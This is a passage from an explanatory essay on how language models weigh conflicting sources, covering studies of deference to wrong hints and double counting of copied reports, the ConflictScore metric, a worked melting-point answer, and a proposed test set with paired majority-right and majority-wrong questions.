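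| Choose the reliable source's answer over an unreliable one's | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Write a summary without the unreliable source's facts | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

When the encyclopaedia and fan fiction both gave an answer, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopaedia, but when only the fan fiction gave one, o3 nearly always repeated it. In one summary, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not factual, then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned. The instructions for the first task made declining the right response, so the failures there are real. The highest rates in the summary task are more debatable because they mostly come from Reddit posts, which may well contain true facts. All three models are well behind those of late 2026.

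### When changing an answer is reasonable

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, September 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. The models answered each question on its own, then again with an added sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong. On questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to the suggested wrong option 41.1% of the time when the sentence cited an expert and 12.5% when it cited "most people who saw this question". A sentence reporting a majority evidently had less influence than one reporting an expert's opinion, even though repeated documents had a strong effect in the January study.

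The researchers knew that the option was wrong, but the models didn't. When the expert chose the correct option, accuracy rose from about half to 85%. To judge whether a switch is reasonable, treat the model as one more source and weight both by accuracy, under the same assumptions as before. If the model is right with probability *p* and the other source with probability *r*, the odds in favour of the source's answer over the model's own are

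[*r*/(1 − *r*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

Without a cue, the four models answered 43% to 59% of the questions correctly. If a model is right 50% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a source that is right 90% of the time, 1 to 1 for a source that is right 50% of the time, and 4 to 1 against a source that is right 20% of the time. Some of the audit's prompts stated these three source accuracies.

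| Model | Switched when the source was 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma has the worst score in the last column but arguably the most sensible pattern. GPT-5.4 looks robust, but it hardly changed its answers for a source much more accurate than itself. Qwen's answers did not depend on the stated accuracy at all, which is hard to justify under any assumptions. A model should resist the 90% source to some extent, because it is probably more confident than usual on the questions it first answers correctly. Ravikiran and Vohra say that their results do not establish when deference is rational.

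An October audit included prompts that gave no reason to switch. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to four-option questions, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". They sampled hundreds of answers to each question and measured the change in the log-odds of the hinted option, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all the others. For a source with a stated accuracy of *r*, the change should equal the source's weight from the earlier formula, with three wrong options:

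ln(3*r*/(1 − *r*))

A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time, the accuracy of random guessing, should leave the log-odds of the hinted option unchanged, and a hint from a less accurate source should lower them. But Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved towards the hinted option even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25% or 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still added 0.44 on average, enough to raise an option's probability from 25% to about 34%. Hints from the dog added at least 2, enough to raise it from 25% to 71%.

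The models could respond to a plain denial. When the hint was that the answer was *not* X, the log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models have only a few billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest models. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models given conflicting texts, numbers and forecasts followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability.

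### A procedure for answering

A model should first check that the claims conflict. Two melting points may belong to different crystal forms, and two populations to different years. The values 154.1 ± 0.2 and 153.9 ± 0.3 don't conflict, because their error ranges overlap. The prompt reproduced in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) asks a model to name the type of conflict, if any, in its search results. This is worth doing because *DRAGged into Conflicts* found that models handled conflicts more appropriately when the prompt either named the type of conflict or asked them to work it out.

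The next step is to group the reports by origin, using citations, dates and shared mistakes. Printing a source's name beside each passage is not enough. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment in which source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

Telling a model to count each source once is also not enough. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali tested that instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (November 2026), using questions with two possible answers. Each prompt gave three reports from each of two sources and stated how accurate the reports were and how strongly errors from the same source were correlated, so the correct probability could be calculated from the prompt. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports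 if their errors are uncorrelated, as 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and as one if the reports are copies.

When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Applying the instruction to correct probabilities would add almost exactly that much error, so both models must have been close to the correct probabilities before they received it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when errors were unrelated, but better when the reports were copies. The eight tables should count once, but three separate measurements by one laboratory should count for more than one and usually less than three.

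The model should then list the groups by origin, with the value, method and uncertainty for each, before it answers. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models either a record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses, and measured how many new tosses it took to counterbalance them. It took 20 to 53 new tosses to counterbalance the record and 9 to 151 to counterbalance the summary. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, it took 58 to 67 for both forms. The models also followed a written count when it was wrong, so a mistake in the list of groups would carry over into the answer.

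The model should then consider the methods and the outside checks described earlier, such as repeating a calculation or consulting the original record. Its own memory of a value should not count as an extra origin, because it may have learned the value from the same handbook. *CLEAR* (2026), a system for medical questions, is more cautious about new evidence. When the model's memory and a local collection of documents agree, newly retrieved evidence can overrule them only if it addresses the question directly, comes from credible sources, explicitly supports the new answer, and explains why the old one is less appropriate.

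The modern melting-point papers meet the first three conditions, but they meet the last only if one of them explains the handbook's error. Such a rule makes sense where a hasty change could harm a patient, but applying it everywhere would leave widely copied errors uncorrected until someone explained them.

After these steps, the model can decide what kind of answer to give.

| Answer | When it is right |
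|---|---|
| Choose one value | A record or much stronger independent evidence favours one of several answers that exclude each other |
| Combine values | Nobody has found a fault that rules out any of the separate measurements |
| Report the disagreement | The evidence is evenly matched, its origins are unknown, both claims may be true, or the dispute is about values |

A model that combines conflicting figures or chooses one can still mention the disagreement, and should when the user is likely to come across the other figure. It need not mention every misprint.

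### Measuring whether an answer reports the disagreement

*ConflictScore*, from June 2026, measures how well an answer acknowledges conflicts in its documents. A language model splits the answer into single claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The other is the fraction of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all claims. Lower is better for both scores.

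The claim "it melts at 152.0 °C" has eight supporting documents and two contradicting ones, so its ratio is 2/10, or 0.2. The claim "it melts at about 154 °C" is the better answer, but it gets a worse ratio of 0.8 because the method treats all documents equally, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. If each origin counted once, the ratios would be 0.67 for 152.0 °C and 0.33 for about 154 °C.

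The method also counts a document as supporting a claim if the document supports only part of it. A sentence giving both figures and where they came from would therefore have ten supporters and a score of zero. The sentence "sources give either 152 or 154 °C" would get the same result, though it is much less useful. The score can show whether an answer hides a conflict, but a separate test has to check whether the answer resolves the conflict correctly.

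Detailed instructions to acknowledge conflicts made little difference in reports about 100 contentious subjects. They lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's share of conflicting claims from 51.3% to 50.2% and raised Qwen3-32B's from 53.9% to 55.8%. The scoring may be part of the problem, since it can turn "A reports X; B reports Y" into two contradictory claims.

Telling a model which conflicts the method had found, and letting it answer again, worked better on a test of common misconceptions. Where the method found conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one published example of a right answer made wrong, a model first said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. It changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative documents said that chewing was illegal too. A list of conflicts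 doesn't protect a model when most of the documents are wrong, unless the model also checks where they got their information.

### An answer to the melting-point question

Suppose a user asks for the melting point, and the system retrieves the ten documents but not the handbook's original source. A good answer would be:

> The value is about 154 °C. Two separate modern measurements give 154.1 ± 0.2 and 153.9 ± 0.3 °C, which combine to 154.0 ± 0.2 °C. Many tables give 152.0 °C, but the eight I found all copy one 1931 handbook. I don't know why its value is lower. The sample may have been impure, but I found no record of its purity. Including the handbook's value as a third measurement would give about 153.8 ± 0.4 °C. If you need an accuracy better than half a degree, I suggest measuring a purified sample.

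The figure comes first because most users want only that. The answer explains why the more common value has less weight, and mentions impurity only as a possibility because no document confirms it. If the user had asked for a single number to put in a table, "154 °C" would be enough.

A model without a search tool can't write this answer honestly, because its weights contain no list of which sources copied which. If it gives 152.0 a probability of 80%, it should present 152.0 as the commonly published value and suggest checking it, without inventing a history for the number.

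### A test set

A useful test set would start with several hundred invented compounds, people and events, so that a model can't rely on memory. Each question would come with about ten documents, with enough detail to trace where their claims came from. The wrong values should be plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an error more readily when they already considered it likely, so arbitrary wrong values would make the test too easy.

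The tester then changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the documents | What a good model should do |
|---|---|
| Add 8 or 80 reworded copies of one report | Keep the same answer and the same confidence |
| Add a separate measurement | Move towards it, by an amount that depends on its precision |
| Replace copies with repeated measurements by one laboratory | Give them more weight than one report, but less than fully independent ones if they share errors |
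| Swap two invented source names, leaving the methods in place | Keep the same answer |
| Swap two sources' stated track records | Move towards the value that now has the better record |
| Reverse the order of the documents | Keep the same answer |
| Change a source's stated accuracy | Follow it more as accuracy rises, ignore it at chance, and move away below chance |
| Remove all information about origins | Become less certain and report the disagreement |
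| Add an irrelevant sentence | Keep the same answer |

If a question has four equally likely options and the only evidence is one source's choice, the probability of that option should equal the source's stated accuracy, which means 90% for a source that is right 90% of the time and zero for one that is always wrong. The irrelevant sentence measures how often answers change for no reason. Ravikiran and Vohra included such a sentence but did not report how often it led models to the wrong option the study tracked, so their smallest switching rates are hard to interpret.

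The tester should record the probabilities of all plausible answers, or sample many times, because comparing the true answer with only one wrong answer inflates the score.

The most important questions come in pairs that use the same ten values. One version is the melting-point example, where the right answer is 154. In the other, the right answer is 152 because eight separate laboratories measured 152.0 and the remaining two shared a badly calibrated thermometer.

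A model that always follows the majority gets one of each pair right, and so does a model that always rejects it. If a model looks only at the values and follows the majority with probability *q*, the version where the majority is right contributes *q*/2 to its expected score and the other version contributes (1 − *q*)/2, so the total is 50% whatever *q* is. To do better, the model has to use the information about origins.

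If a test includes only questions on which the majority of sources is wrong, a model that rejects every majority will get a perfect score. Developers who trained a model to do well on such a test could end up with one that tells users ethanol melts at −130 °C because nine sources out of ten say −114. If the majority were right on 90% of ordinary questions, that model would be wrong on at least 90% of them. The tester should therefore publish separate scores for right and wrong majorities, along with the share of pairs in which the model answered both the right-majority and the wrong-majority version correctly. A model that always follows or always rejects the majority scores zero on that last measure, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%.
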